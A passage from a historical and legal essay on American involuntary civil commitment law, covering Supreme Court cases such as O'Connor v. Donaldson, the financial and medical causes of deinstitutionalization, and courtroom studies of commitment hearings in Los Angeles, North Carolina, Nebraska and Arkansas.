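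Washington's legislature widened the state's law again in 1979 by expanding the definition of grave disability and adding destruction of property as a form of serious harm.

The standard spread through the states more slowly than *Lessard*'s reputation might suggest. A law review comment from about 1976, *O'Connor v. Donaldson*, sorted the laws of 51 jurisdictions by their grounds for commitment.

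| Ground for commitment, about 1976 | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Danger, or inability to care for oneself | 20 |
| Need for treatment, if the person cannot make a reasonable decision about it | 13 |
| Welfare of the person or of others | 6 |
| Need for treatment, or fitness for hospitalization | 12 |

Twenty-five of these jurisdictions still allowed commitment based on a need for treatment, about as many as the 24 in the American Bar Foundation's 1971 survey. The two counts use different categories, so the comparison is rough. Thirteen of the 25 now protected people who could make their own decisions about treatment. The other 12 included large states such as New York and Ohio.

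By about 1980 nearly every state required danger or some kind of grave disability for commitment, either in its statute or through its courts' interpretation of it. In 1984 Dan McCorquodale, who chaired the California Legislature's hearing on the LPS Act, claimed that almost every other state had replaced its procedures with ones "based upon the LPS model". He was probably right about how many states had changed but gave California too much credit, since many laws resembled the Massachusetts statute or *Lessard* more closely than the LPS Act.

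### *Jackson v. Indiana*

The Supreme Court's first major ruling on the limits of commitment concerned how long and for what reasons a state could hold someone. The Court did not set a national test of dangerousness.

Theon Jackson was deaf, could not speak, and had the mental ability of a young child. Indiana charged him with two robberies involving a total of about nine dollars. A judge found him unfit to stand trial and committed him until he became "sane", though doctors thought he probably never would. Jackson could therefore have spent his life in an institution without a trial or the proof Indiana required to commit anyone else.

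In *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Indiana could hold a defendant as unfit for trial only for the reasonable time needed to find out whether he was likely to become fit soon. If he was not, the state had to release him or start an ordinary civil commitment case. More broadly, the Court held that the nature and length of a commitment must "bear some reasonable relation to the purpose" behind it.

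This rule limits commitment without listing the purposes a state may pursue. A state that confines a man because he is dangerous must release him once he is safe, unless it has another lawful reason to keep him. If it confines him for treatment, it has trouble justifying years of confinement without treatment. The Michigan judges used the rule against a scheme that allowed up to 240 days of temporary detention.

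### The right to treatment

In 1960 Morton Birnbaum, a doctor and lawyer, proposed that committed patients had a right to treatment. *The Supreme Court Examines Civil Commitment Issues* describes how Judge David Bazelon accepted the idea in *Rouse v. Cameron* (1966). Bazelon reasoned that the purpose of involuntary hospitalization was treatment, so a patient who received none could seek a writ of habeas corpus.

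Alabama's Bryce Hospital became the main test. In *Wyatt v. Stickney* (1971), Judge Frank Johnson of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, who later wrote *Lynch*, heard a class action brought by patients' guardians and some state mental health employees. He found that the hospital was failing its patients because it lacked money. He held that a shortage of staff or facilities could not excuse this, as excerpts in the Global Health and Human Rights Database show. In 1972 he ordered detailed minimum standards. The lawsuit lasted 33 years, according to Psychiatric News' *Landmark Suit Arrives At Long-Awaited End* (2004).

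Such a right might have supported a different reform, in which states could still commit people who needed care but had to provide it. It would not have stopped a state from confining a harmless person who did not want treatment. A state could also respond by releasing patients instead of hiring doctors.

### Kenneth Donaldson's requests to leave

Kenneth Donaldson brought the question to the Supreme Court. The Florida judge who committed him in 1957 told him he would take some medication and leave in a few weeks. Donaldson stayed until July 1971, in a ward where a third of the patients had come through the criminal courts and some of the beds touched. In his first ten years he spent less than three hours in total talking with the two doctors responsible for him, J. B. O'Connor and John Gumanis. He refused drugs because he was a Christian Scientist and did not believe he was ill. Gumanis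 denied him job training, partly because it would have given him a typewriter for writing court petitions.

The law review comment describes repeated offers to take Donaldson in. A halfway house in Minneapolis offered in 1963, but the hospital replied that it would release him only to his parents, who were in their seventies. John Lembcke, a college friend, tried four times. Hospital officials asked for the parents' permission, which Lembcke obtained, and later demanded a newer copy. He gave up because "after requirements were met, requirements were increased". The hospital released Donaldson after O'Connor had retired and Donaldson had sued.

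At trial, the judge told the jurors that the state could not keep a harmless patient without treating him. They found that Donaldson was not dangerous and had received no treatment, and awarded him $38,500 from the two doctors. The federal appeals court upheld the verdict and recognized a constitutional right to treatment. It reasoned that a state acts arbitrarily if it confines a man for treatment and then does not treat him, and that the state owed patients treatment in exchange for the weaker safeguards at commitment hearings.

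### A narrow holding

In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), Justice Potter Stewart wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that Florida had violated Donaldson's right to liberty. A state could not confine a harmless person just to raise his standard of living or to spare the public from people who seemed odd. The Court held that a state could not confine "without more" a person who was not dangerous and could survive safely in freedom, alone or with help from willing family or friends.

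The justices declined to decide whether Donaldson had a right to treatment, because the jury's findings already left Florida with no valid reason to hold him. They sent the damages award back to the lower courts to consider whether the doctors had relied on state law in good faith. The journalist Pete Earley describes Birnbaum's dismay that the Court had avoided his argument.

Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result but objected to using treatment to justify weaker safeguards, which he thought would let a state take away people's rights as long as it offered them something in return. That is a strong objection to trading safeguards for treatment, but a weaker one to the argument that a state must carry out its stated purpose for confining someone. In *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), the Court recognized that a man with a severe intellectual disability had a right to safe conditions and some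 training. It has never recognized a general right to psychiatric treatment.

### Why *O'Connor* does not require imminent danger

*O'Connor* protects people from confinement if they are harmless, can live safely outside an institution and are receiving only custody. Lawyers often cite it as the case that made danger a constitutional requirement, but the holding does not cover anyone who fails to meet all three conditions. A woman who is dying because she will not eat, for example, cannot survive safely in freedom, even if she has never thought of suicide. Stewart wrote in a footnote that a person can be "dangerous to himself" simply because he is helpless to avoid the hazards of freedom.

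Stewart also did not say what "more", in the phrase "without more", could justify confining a harmless person who can live safely outside an institution. It might include effective treatment for a serious illness, since the justices expressly left open whether a state could commit someone only to treat him. But Stewart also wrote that there was "no constitutional basis" for confining people who "are dangerous to no one and can live safely in freedom", which seems to rule that out. The law review comment notes this conflict. The narrower reading, that the question remains open, is safer because a general remark should not settle a question that the justices declined to decide in the same opinion.

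The Nebraska panel decided the question anyway six months later. It quoted Burger's statement that a state could not justify confinement "solely by providing treatment", although no other justice had joined his opinion.

In *O'Connor*, the Supreme Court did not specify how soon harm must occur or require proof of a recent act. The justices were deciding whether Florida could hold a man whom its own staff considered harmless, so they had no reason to consider imminence. Four years later, in *Addington*, the Court addressed the standard of proof a state must meet.

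States that require imminent danger therefore do so because of their own laws or other courts' decisions, and legislatures can still debate what "imminent" means. In 2019, Hawaii redefined it to include harm that may occur within 45 days, according to the Treatment Advocacy Center's *HI grade sheet 2025* (2025).

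## What drove the reform: abuses, ideas, drugs and money

By about 1980 nearly every state had narrowed its commitment law, and the number of patients in state mental hospitals had fallen by three-quarters. The sociologist William Gronfein called the fall in patients "operational deinstitutionalization" and the laws, programs and court rulings that aimed at it "policy deinstitutionalization" (Harcourt, 2011, *Reducing Mass Incarceration*). The dates suggest that the two had largely different causes.

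### When the hospitals emptied

Mechanic and Rochefort (1990), in *Deinstitutionalization*, give figures for all state and county mental hospitals in the country.

| Year | Patients at year's end | Change over five years | Admissions that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 512,501 | | 152,286 |
| 1955 | 558,922 | +9% | 178,003 |
| 1960 | 535,540 | −4% | 234,791 |
| 1965 | 475,202 | −11% | 316,664 |
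| 1970 | 337,619 | −29% | 384,511 |
| 1975 | 193,436 | −43% | 376,156 |
| 1980 | 132,164 | −32% | not comparable |

More than half of the fall in the hospital population between 1955 and 1980 had happened by the end of 1970. By then the LPS Act had been in force for 18 months, Massachusetts had just rewritten its law, and *Lessard* was almost two years away. New commitment laws therefore cannot have started the fall and can explain very little of its first half. They could have contributed in the early 1970s, when the hospitals emptied fastest.

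Even that contribution is hard to see in the admissions figures. Admissions more than doubled between 1955 and 1970 and were only slightly lower in 1975. They should have dropped sharply if stricter laws had emptied the hospitals by keeping people out. The hospitals shrank because patients left sooner. The average stay fell from 421 days in 1969 to 143 in 1982. Time limits like California's may have shortened some stays, but hospitals were discharging people faster before most states had them.

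California changed its commitment law first, so it should offer the best evidence of the law's influence. The number of patients in its hospitals fell 29 percent between 1959 and the end of 1966, before the change, to 26,567. By January 1975 it was 6,431, according to Capitol Weekly. If these counts cover the same kinds of patients, the number fell about 5 percent a year before 1967 and about 16 percent a year afterwards.

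California's hospital population fell about twice as fast as the nation's both before and after the Act. Nationally, the yearly decline was about 2.4 percent from 1960 to 1965 and 8.6 percent from 1965 to 1975. The speed of California's decline after 1967 is therefore not good evidence that the Act had an effect. It may still have had one, because the earlier declines had probably removed the patients who were easiest to discharge, and California's decline might have slowed without the Act.

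### What the drugs can explain

The usual explanation for the fall in patient numbers is the arrival of antipsychotic drugs. Chlorpromazine, sold as Thorazine, became the first widely available antipsychotic in 1954. By 1956 doctors had prescribed it to more than two million patients, and at least 37 states were using it or a similar drug in their hospitals. The number of patients peaked in 1955, so the timing seems to fit.

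In the five years after the peak, the hospitals lost only 4 percent of their patients even though the drugs were already in wide use, a smaller decline than one would expect if the drugs were driving it. Gronfein compared the states and found no statistical relationship between the introduction of the drugs and the decline in patients. But this comparison cannot reveal much about the drugs' effect, because most states adopted them within about two years of each other.

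The drugs probably made large-scale discharge possible without causing it. They controlled the most disturbing symptoms, which let staff use fewer restraints and gave families some confidence about having a relative at home. But according to Mechanic and Rochefort, hospitals now willing to discharge patients often had nowhere to send them and no way to support them. The drugs also changed what politicians thought possible. In 1963 President Kennedy cited them when he proposed a national network of community mental health centers.

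Those centers explain the fall even less well. By 1980 the federal government had funded just over 700 of the 1,500 it planned, and many of them served people with milder problems. Gronfein found no relationship between the centers' activity in the 1970s and the decline in hospital patients.

### How a state saved money by moving a patient

He did find one for Medicaid, which Congress created in 1965 to pay for poor people's medical care with federal and state money. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid’s Institution for Mental Diseases (IMD) Exclusion* (2025) explains that federal money could not pay for patients in institutions that mainly treat mental illness, a restriction that still exists. Congress wanted the states to remain responsible for psychiatric hospitals, as they had been for a century. From the start, it let states choose to cover patients aged 65 and over, and in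 1972 it added an exception for those under 21. Since then, the ban has applied to adults from 21 through 64.

Medicaid did pay for nursing homes, and the federal government covered at least half the bill. Disability income gave states another way to shift costs to the federal government. Social Security Disability Insurance began in 1956 for disabled workers aged 50 and over, and Congress later widened it. In 1972 Congress added Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which the federal government paid for in full. It went to people who were too old or disabled to work and did not qualify for the older benefits, but generally not to people living in public institutions.

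Suppose a year in a state hospital costs $10,000, a year in a nursing home $8,000, and a year in a boarding home $3,000, which SSI covers. These prices are invented, but who pays them follows the rules of the early 1970s, with the state and federal governments splitting Medicaid costs equally.

| Patient and placement | State pays | Federal government pays |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 45, state hospital | $10,000 | $0 |
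| Aged 45, nursing home | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Aged 45, boarding home | $0 | $3,000 |
| Aged 70, state hospital that Medicaid covers | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Aged 70, nursing home | $4,000 | $4,000 |

Moving the 45-year-old saves the state $6,000 or $10,000. The state would save money even if the nursing home cost more than the hospital. If the nursing home cost $12,000, the state would pay $6,000 instead of $10,000, although taxpayers as a whole would pay $2,000 more.

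Moving the 70-year-old saves the state only $1,000 if Medicaid already covers his hospital bed, yet old people were among the first to be moved. Grob (1995), in *The Paradox of Deinstitutionalization*, reports that states began shifting them to nursing homes immediately after Medicaid passed, and that the number of people in nursing homes nearly doubled in the 1960s, from about 470,000 to 928,000. Medicaid's ban on paying for mental institutions therefore cannot be the whole reason patients were moved. Part of the reason may be that states could choose whether to cover old people in mental hospitals, so a state without that coverage saved as much by moving an old patient as a younger one. There were also nursing homes to take old people, and officials like Lanterman had complained for years that confused old people did not belong in mental hospitals.

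*Returning the Mentally Disabled to the Community* (1977), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, likewise found that federal financing encouraged states to transfer patients to nursing homes and other places that were often unsuitable. The rules also made private boarding homes more attractive than public ones. Until Congress changed the law in 1976, a person could lose some or all of his SSI if a public agency ran or helped support the home he lived in.

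States could not shift every cost to Medicaid. Connecticut claimed Medicaid money for psychiatric patients in Middletown Haven, a licensed nursing facility, and argued that such a facility could not also be a mental institution. In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the state, holding that a facility could be both.

The timing supports the financial explanation better than the medical one, since the yearly decline in hospital patients jumped in the decade after Medicaid began. Gronfein found that hospitals emptied faster in states more heavily involved in Medicaid, especially in its payments to nursing homes. Causation could partly run the other way, because a state already determined to discharge patients had more reason to spend Medicaid money on nursing homes. SSI paid its first benefits in 1974, so it cannot explain why the hospitals lost 29 percent of their patients between 1965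 and 1970.

### Scull's fiscal argument and its critics

The sociologist Andrew Scull made money the center of his explanation in *Decarceration* (1977). Borowski's *Book Review* of the second edition summarizes his argument. Scull first argued that the drugs could not account for the decline. Critics of asylums had also made much the same complaints a century earlier with little effect, so he concluded that something else, a fiscal crisis, must explain why governments acted on them in the twentieth century. Welfare spending was growing faster than governments could raise revenue, so they looked for a cheaper way to manage people they had previously locked up, and they justified it in the language of rehabilitation and rights.

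Borowski objected that several Western European countries supposedly faced the same crisis but did not empty their hospitals nearly as fast. He also doubted that there was a crisis when patient numbers began to fall in the 1950s, since governments were then expanding welfare. Drawing on Paul Lerman's work, he added that funding for the old hospitals kept growing as their patients left, and that nursing homes, halfway houses and psychiatric wards in general hospitals required new public spending.

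The European comparison is the strongest of these objections, because it shows that financial pressure alone does not empty hospitals. The others do not separate state from federal spending. State officials could be short of money while Congress was creating generous programs, and they could use those programs to shift costs to the federal government. Total public spending could then rise while a state's own share fell. Scull has since offered evidence that state budgets were strained early. In an interview republished as Bunk's *What Was Psychiatric Deinstitutionalization?*, he says that mental hospitals took 30 percent of New York State's budget in 1950.

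But if states mainly wanted to save money on hospitals, many of them did it badly. The number of state and county mental hospitals rose from 275 in 1955 to 334 in 1973. A half-empty hospital still needs heating, maintenance and a kitchen, so when one patient leaves, the state saves much less than the average cost of a bed. The large savings come from closing wards and dismissing staff, which local residents and employees resisted. California had closed three hospitals and laid off more than 2,000 workers by 1975. In most states, however, hospitals still took most of the mental health budget in 1977, according to GAO.

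Lerman himself attributed more of the change to the federal government and less to planning. He compared mental hospitals with institutions for people with intellectual disabilities and for young offenders, which also lost residents. The share of young people in public training schools fell by about 30 percent between 1970 and 1977. Neither antipsychotic drugs nor a new test for civil commitment can explain that decline. In his account, federal money let states replace old institutions with new ones, through hasty decisions at several levels of government.

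Gerald Grob, a leading historian of American mental health policy, attributed the shift out of the hospitals to several causes. They included psychiatrists' success with outpatient treatment in the Second World War, their growing interest in patients' environments, a belief that early treatment in the community would prevent hospitalization, new therapies, and the federal government's larger role in welfare. Scull, reviewing Grob's 1991 history, *Mental Health Policy in Modern America*, called the book's claim to explain that shift "false and misleading".

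A list like Grob's is weak because it does not rank the causes, so almost any evidence fits it. But in 1995 Grob did rank them to some extent. He wrote that discharges accelerated after 1970 because of federal benefits that had no direct connection with mental health policy, and that court decisions "merely confirmed existing trends". In their quarrel, he and Scull disagreed less about what emptied the hospitals after 1965 than about whether anyone had planned it.

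### Exposés and the case against the hospital

None of this explains why legislators and judges chose danger as the test for commitment. A state that wanted to save money could discharge patients under the old laws, as California did before 1967.

Public disgust with the hospitals began long before the new laws. During the Second World War, conscientious objectors worked as attendants in understaffed mental hospitals, and some of them told reporters what they saw. In 1943 the *Cleveland Press* published their accounts of Cleveland State Hospital. As a result, a grand jury investigated and the superintendent lost his job. *Life* magazine followed with photographs in "Bedlam 1946", and *Reader's Digest* described hundreds of naked patients herded into filthy wards. Harcourt also credits novels such as *The Snake Pit* and *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, and the 1967 documentary *Titicut Follies*,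 with turning the public against the institutions.

The exposés did not lead directly to stricter limits on commitment. The number of patients kept rising for nine years after "Bedlam 1946", and the federal model statute of 1951 made it easier to commit people without telling them first. Readers who saw the photographs in "Bedlam 1946" could reasonably conclude that the hospitals needed more doctors and money. To conclude that the state should confine fewer people, they also had to believe that even a decent hospital might do harm.

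Sociologists argued that mental hospitals caused some of the disability that doctors saw in long-term patients. Erving Goffman spent about a year in the mid-1950s observing life at St. Elizabeths, the federal mental hospital in Washington. In *Asylums* (1961) he described it as a "total institution", where people sleep, work and spend their free time under one authority, cut off from the outside world. Staff take away a new patient's clothes, possessions and privacy, and if he protests or withdraws, they may record that as a symptom. Over time he learns to behave as the institution expects, and the longer he stays, the less able he is to live anywhere else.

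Labelling theory extended the argument to the period before admission. In *Being Mentally Ill* (1966), Thomas Scheff argued that behavior that breaks unspoken social rules and has no other name, such as talking to people who are not there, is common and usually goes unnoticed or stops. But once officials call a person mentally ill, he argued, other people treat him as ill, reward him for accepting the description and punish him for rejecting it. A temporary episode can then become a lasting role. If he was right, a careless commitment hearing can help create the illness that officials believe they have found.

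Both arguments gave reformers reason to distrust short hearings and long stays, but neither shows that psychosis begins with a label. Families usually see frightening symptoms well before any official is involved. Goffman's evidence came largely from one hospital with thousands of patients, so it is weak evidence about the effects of two weeks on a small ward. Mechanic and Rochefort, who are sympathetic to community care, think most of the ideas behind the movement were "either undocumented or false".

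The emphasis on danger came from lawyers, who already had a tradition of asking what harm justifies taking away a person's freedom. It did not follow from the work of Goffman and Scheff, because someone could accept everything they wrote and conclude instead that the state should commit only people whom a hospital would clearly help.

### The civil-liberties lawyers

Scull asked why governments finally listened, and the answer for the law differs from the answer for the hospitals. Elizabeth Packard could not take her case to federal court in the 1860s. A century later, patients could sue there under Section 1983, lawyers were willing to take their cases, and those lawyers could base their arguments on *Gault*, a recent Supreme Court decision.

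Many of the mental health lawyers had learned their work in the civil rights movement. Harcourt compares their campaign to the fight against segregated schools by the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organization. The NAACP won a series of narrower cases, each of which made the next easier, before it asked the Supreme Court to end segregation everywhere. The mental health lawyers challenged commitment procedures and hospital conditions side by side, since *Wyatt*, the Alabama case about treatment, came a year before *Lessard*. Harcourt, however, describes them as attacking procedures first and conditions second.

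The comparison also overstates how centrally organized the campaign was. Alberta Lessard found her own lawyers at Milwaukee Legal Services, an office that represented people who could not afford to pay. The federal antipoverty program had funded such offices around the country since 1965. Their salaried lawyers could bring a constitutional challenge on behalf of every patient in a state, while an Arizona lawyer who earned $10 a case had no reason to spend four years on one.

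Bruce Ennis came closest to leading a national effort. He ran a project on the rights of mental patients at the New York Civil Liberties Union, the state affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, and represented Kenneth Donaldson in the Supreme Court. In 1972 he and other lawyers founded the Mental Health Law Project in Washington to bring test cases. Ennis wrote in his book *Prisoners of Psychiatry* (1972) that he wanted to end involuntary hospitalization altogether. His arguments about bad hearings and bad predictions did not depend on that goal, but he would have opposed commitment even if both had been much better.

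Rael Jean Isaac and Virginia Armat blamed lawyers like Ennis for the emptying of the hospitals in the 1970s. A critical review of their book in The American Prospect (1991) notes that they accepted the role of drugs in the 1960s but thought the process then got out of hand. The hospitals did empty fastest between 1970 and 1975, when the lawyers were winning. But Medicaid was also growing in those years, and the decline had already accelerated before the lawyers won much.

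Lawsuits over treatment probably did more to reduce the number of patients than lawsuits over commitment, because discharging patients was cheaper than hiring doctors for them. Alabama released thousands of patients after *Wyatt*. Harcourt, following the psychiatrist E. Fuller Torrey, a prominent critic of the reforms, says that some advocates wanted to empty the wards and saw an unattainable standard of treatment as the best way to do it. Others who sued for better treatment may not have shared that aim. Birnbaum, who first proposed a right to treatment, wanted patients to get care.

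### Motives on record and motives inferred

Some of the aims behind these changes were public at the time. Kennedy told Congress in 1963 that the number of patients could fall by half within a decade or two. Lanterman, Petris and the *Lessard* judges said they wanted to protect people's liberty.

The claim that states changed their commitment laws to save money has much less support. California's Department of Finance feared that the LPS Act would raise costs, which would be surprising if the Act had been a plan to cut them. Wisconsin, Hawaii and other states spent years in court defending their power to commit people who needed care. Their lawyers may have defended the statutes out of duty, but a state that wanted fewer patients could have given in. Money more plausibly explains why reform met so little resistance. Rose (1979), in *Deciphering Deinstitutionalization*, attributes both parties'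 rapid support for community care to its combined promise of social reform and large savings.

Congress does not seem to have intended Medicaid to empty the hospitals, since it expected the states to keep paying for them. *In Defense of Deinstitutionalization* (1979), a reply to Rose, calls the arrival of Medicaid and SSI "fortuitous". It says that reformers had seen smaller hospitals as a cause much like minority civil rights, and that critics only later attributed sinister motives to the movement.

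Grob thought that state officials moved old people into nursing homes because Washington would pay, not out of kindness. He inferred this from the incentives and the officials' actions. The inference is strong, because they moved patients soon after the money became available and paid little attention to the quality of the homes. Scull's larger claim, that talk of rights and rehabilitation served to justify a decision about money, rests on the same kind of evidence but concerns the motives of many more people. It fits a budget officer better than it fits Lanterman, who had wanted the savings from the hospitals to pay for care outside them. In 1977, according to Morain, he complained to President Carter's commission on mental health that "the dollar has not followed the patient".

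## What changed in courtrooms and hospitals

The new laws specified what judges had to find before confining someone. Researchers then studied whether judges followed these requirements, and whether hospitals were holding different people or holding them for less time. The two main courtroom studies, from Los Angeles and North Carolina, include only hearings observed after the reform, so they can't show directly what it changed. Some of the hospital studies have figures from before and after the reform, but these are easy to misread.

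### California's first two years

The ENKI Research Institute studied the LPS Act from 1969 to 1971. Hart reports that in its figures, 31 to 55 percent of admissions were based on danger, depending on the city and the period. About 60 percent of those patients were dangerous to themselves and 40 percent to others. Danger to others therefore accounted for about 12 to 22 percent of all admissions, and grave disability must have accounted for most of the admissions not based on danger.

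Hospitals seldom used the 90-day commitment for people who threatened others. Victor Haddox, a psychiatrist at the University of Southern California, told Hart that he had testified in about 3,000 hearings under the Act, none of which concerned a 90-day detention. By contrast, courts usually approved temporary conservatorships without a hearing or review.

Some people who worked with the Act told the institute that a hospital could not hold a patient as dangerous to others unless a psychiatrist or police officer had seen him do something specific to someone, though the Act doesn't say that. The Los Angeles district attorney's office, which argued for commitment in these hearings, said officials could begin a detention without a specific example of dangerous behavior. A few psychiatrists treated "gravely disabled" as if it meant "in need of treatment".

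Hart concluded that California was committing fewer people, apparently without exposing the public to more danger. His evidence that commitments had fallen was the interview with Haddox, who saw only the cases in which he testified. The institute also finished its work a year before the July 1972 deadline for seeking conservatorships for long-term patients, so it could not count how many of them the counties kept. Hart doubted that psychiatrists had changed their approach. He thought they still decided who needed custody and then described those people in the words of the statute.

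### Three days in Los Angeles

For *Involuntary Commitment for Mental Disorder* (1977), Carol Warren observed the hearings of 100 people who had petitioned for release after a 72-hour hold. She found that the state often began by claiming a patient was dangerous to others, dangerous to himself and gravely disabled, but that by the hearing the case had been "bargained down" to grave disability.

John Monahan reworked her figures in *Empirical Analyses of Civil Commitment*. The first three rows of the table overlap because officials could allege several grounds against one patient.

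| Ground | At the first hold | At the hearing about three days later |
|---|---|---|
| Gravely disabled | 78% | 74% |
| Dangerous to self | 54% | 37% |
| Dangerous to others | 62% | 28% |
| All three | 44% | 12% |
| Gravely disabled only | 11% | 52% |

Monahan thought "bargained down" was misleading because the share of patients called gravely disabled did not rise. The state had usually claimed grave disability from the start, and by the hearing it had dropped the claims that were harder to prove. But some patients may have become less dangerous after three days of medication. If that explains most of the fall from 62 to 28 percent, a very short stay did a great deal of good. Warren's figures can't separate the two explanations.

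The evidence of grave disability often had little to do with food, clothing or shelter. The most common reasons for keeping someone on this ground included earlier hospital stays, refusal to take medication and failure to cooperate with the hospital. A man with an apartment and food at home could lose his case because he refused medication. His refusal might be relevant if he had stopped eating the last time he went without it, but someone would have to testify to that.

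The evidence of danger to others was also weak. Only a minority of the patients whom judges found dangerous to others had been assaultive or threatening, and nobody offered evidence that the harm would be serious or imminent. Patients found dangerous to themselves had generally talked about suicide or attempted it.

In 11 percent of the cases, the state's own psychiatrist testified that the patient was not mentally ill, but the hospital was still holding him. Public defenders routinely did not challenge the diagnosis, and prosecutors introduced more evidence for commitment than the defenders did against it. Families had more influence than the statute suggests. They prompted almost half of the emergency holds, directly or through the police, and a family's rejection of the patient was a main reason for continuing to hold him under all three grounds.

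Only 4 percent of the patients had entered the hospital solely because they seemed dangerous to others. Monahan calculated that Stone's proposal to leave dangerous people to the criminal law, which meant dropping danger to others from the Act, would have exempted only these patients from commitment. Making danger to others the only ground for commitment would have excluded 38 percent, though officials might then have called more people dangerous.

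Warren's unusual sample limits what all these figures can show. Only about a tenth of committed patients petitioned for release, and she observed about a tenth of those. The petitioners may have been the patients whom there was least reason to confine, or they may have been too ill to see why anyone wanted to treat them.

### Asking about danger in North Carolina

Before 1973, two doctors could commit a person in North Carolina by signing certificates. The new law required a hearing and clear, cogent and convincing evidence that the person was mentally ill or inebriate, and imminently dangerous. A person unable to provide for their basic needs counted as dangerous. For *Reformed Commitment Procedures*, Virginia Hiday observed 132 cases in one mostly urban county between September and December 1975.

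Judges there committed only 39.5 percent of the people who came before them. They dismissed 59 cases without a formal hearing because the psychiatrist recommended release or the patient accepted voluntary treatment. The 70 hearings that went ahead averaged 18.5 minutes, about four times the average in Maricopa County, Arizona. Arizona courts had followed psychiatrists' recommendations more than 96 percent of the time. In contested cases in North Carolina, judges followed 42 of the psychiatrists' 56 recommendations to commit, or 75 percent.

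Hiday sorted the 64 contested cases by the most serious danger for which she had heard adequate evidence in court.

| Danger shown in court | People | Psychiatrist recommended commitment | Judge ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent acts | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Violent threats | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Unintentional harm, such as not eating | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| None | 26 | 23 | 12 |

Psychiatrists recommended commitment for 88 percent of the people who were not shown to be dangerous and 87 percent of those who were, so their recommendations hardly depended on the evidence presented in court. Judges committed 46 percent of the first group and 82 percent of the second. These figures probably make the psychiatrists look worse than they were, because most of the people they thought should go home had already left the sample. They also knew things about their patients that nobody mentioned in court.

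Even so, the judges committed 12 people without evidence of any danger and another 15 whose danger she considered remote rather than imminent. One person they committed had thrown a small rock five feet toward relatives standing fifteen feet away. Another had slept outdoors in a sleeping bag at 26 degrees Fahrenheit.

In another case, relatives said that a man was withdrawn, did not eat and could not provide for himself. His lawyer showed that the man had been listening to the World Series in his bedroom and ate at work and in sandwich shops. He had a regular job and owned the house his relatives lived in. His "violence" was a threat to make them move out. The judge admitted that there was no evidence of danger but sided with the psychiatrist, saying that psychiatrists had "tests and tricks not known to us". Judges openly deferred in this way in 15.6 percent of contested cases.

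In 37.1 percent of hearings, neither the judge nor the patient's lawyer asked whether the patient was dangerous or how soon he might do harm. In those hearings, judges followed every recommendation to commit. When the judge or lawyer did ask, judges released 43.2 percent of the people whom psychiatrists wanted to commit. Some psychiatrists changed their recommendation from commitment to release before the hearing, after a lawyer subpoenaed them or threatened to.

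The questions may not have caused the releases, however. Monahan suggested that lawyers and judges asked questions mainly when the written record looked weak, and weak cases would have failed more often anyway. But even where Hiday thought the evidence of imminent danger was adequate, judges committed everyone when nobody asked about it and 72.7 percent when somebody did. Because Hiday judged the evidence after hearing the questions and answers, this comparison only partly separates the strength of a case from the effect of questioning.

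Her count of wrongful commitments depends on her definitions. She called danger imminent if the person was likely to do harm within a week and had acted or made a threat on the day of the petition or while under observation in the hospital. A judge who allowed two weeks, or who counted an attack from the day before, could have lawfully committed some of the people she counted as wrongly committed. Monahan also wanted a second observer, to see whether two people would judge the same evidence alike. In *Court Discretion*, Hiday (1981) describes a larger project in which two researchers attended each of 414 hearings across the state and recorded the testimony independently.

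Monahan concluded from the Los Angeles and North Carolina studies that giving patients a lawyer did not ensure that anyone would argue their side. Wisconsin had the same problem, even though *Lessard* had required an advocate there in 1972. Thomas Zander examined the decision's effects in a 1976 study. In 1977, in *Memmel v. Mundy*, a Wisconsin court set minimum standards for commitment hearings, including an "adversary counsel" who had to represent the patient "zealously within the bounds of the law". Monahan did not blame the lawyers' restraint on laziness, since a lawyer who believes that his client meets the legal test and that treatment is available may not know whether winning would help the client.

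### Why falling numbers can mislead

Hospital records cover many more patients than a researcher can watch in court. But comparing the number of involuntary admissions before and after a new law misstates the law's effect if admissions were already rising or falling.

Suppose a state's hospitals admit 1,000 involuntary patients one year, 900 the next and 800 the year after, because local clinics are treating more people. The legislature then passes a strict commitment law, and admissions fall to 700 and then 600. The yearly average drops 28 percent, from 900 before the law to 650 after it, but admissions were already falling by 100 a year and the law made no difference. If admissions had instead stayed at 800 in both years after the law, the average would still have dropped, from 900 to 800, even though the decline stopped when the law passed.

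In *Effects of a new commitment law on involuntary admissions and service utilization* (1979), James Luckey and John Berman studied everyone committed to Nebraska's three state hospitals before and after a new state law added procedural safeguards and required evidence of dangerous behavior. They used an interrupted time series, in which researchers take many measurements before a change to work out the trend, then check whether later measurements depart from it and for how long. Involuntary admissions dropped immediately, but the drop was temporary.

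This method shows when admissions changed but not why. Nebraska's officials may have needed a few months to learn the new procedures. Relatives and doctors may have learned to describe the same patients in terms of danger, or judges may have become less strict once the law was no longer new. An unrelated event around the same time could also have affected the numbers. A comparison of only the few months before and after the law would have greatly overestimated its lasting effect.

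### Arkansas patients sign themselves in

Involuntary admissions can also fall while little changes inside the hospital. Before 1978, danger was nominally the test for commitment in Arkansas, but a physician could send a mentally ill person to the state hospital by writing that the person needed immediate hospitalization. About half of all admissions happened this way. A court settlement in May 1978 required clear and convincing evidence of danger, shown by a recent overt act, before a court could commit anyone. In April 1979 a new statute abolished admission on a physician's statement.

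*Effects of a New Involuntary Commitment Law* (Faulkner, Bloom and Kundahl-Stanley, 1982) compared state hospital records for three years, each starting in July. The figures here exclude patients sent by criminal courts.

| Year | Voluntary admissions | Involuntary admissions | Average voluntary stay | Average involuntary stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–78 | 373 | 1,296 | 25.8 days | 31.8 days |
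| 1978–79 | 724 | 750 | 25.9 days | 36.1 days |
| 1979–80 | 1,007 | 591 | 28.8 days | 45.6 days |

Involuntary admissions fell by more than half, but total admissions fell only 4 percent. Civil court commitments also changed little, falling from 349 to 317. Many people who would once have been admitted on a doctor's authority seem to have signed themselves in instead.

Some voluntary patients may have had little choice. Hart quotes Szasz's view that a hospital could get a patient's signature by making clear that someone else would sign the commitment papers if he refused. *The Negotiation of Involuntary Civil Commitment* (1984) describes a court where public defenders, state's attorneys and hospital staff settled many cases before a judge heard them, sometimes by arranging a voluntary admission. A patient who accepts such an arrangement avoids a commitment order, but no judge decides whether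 the state could have confined him.

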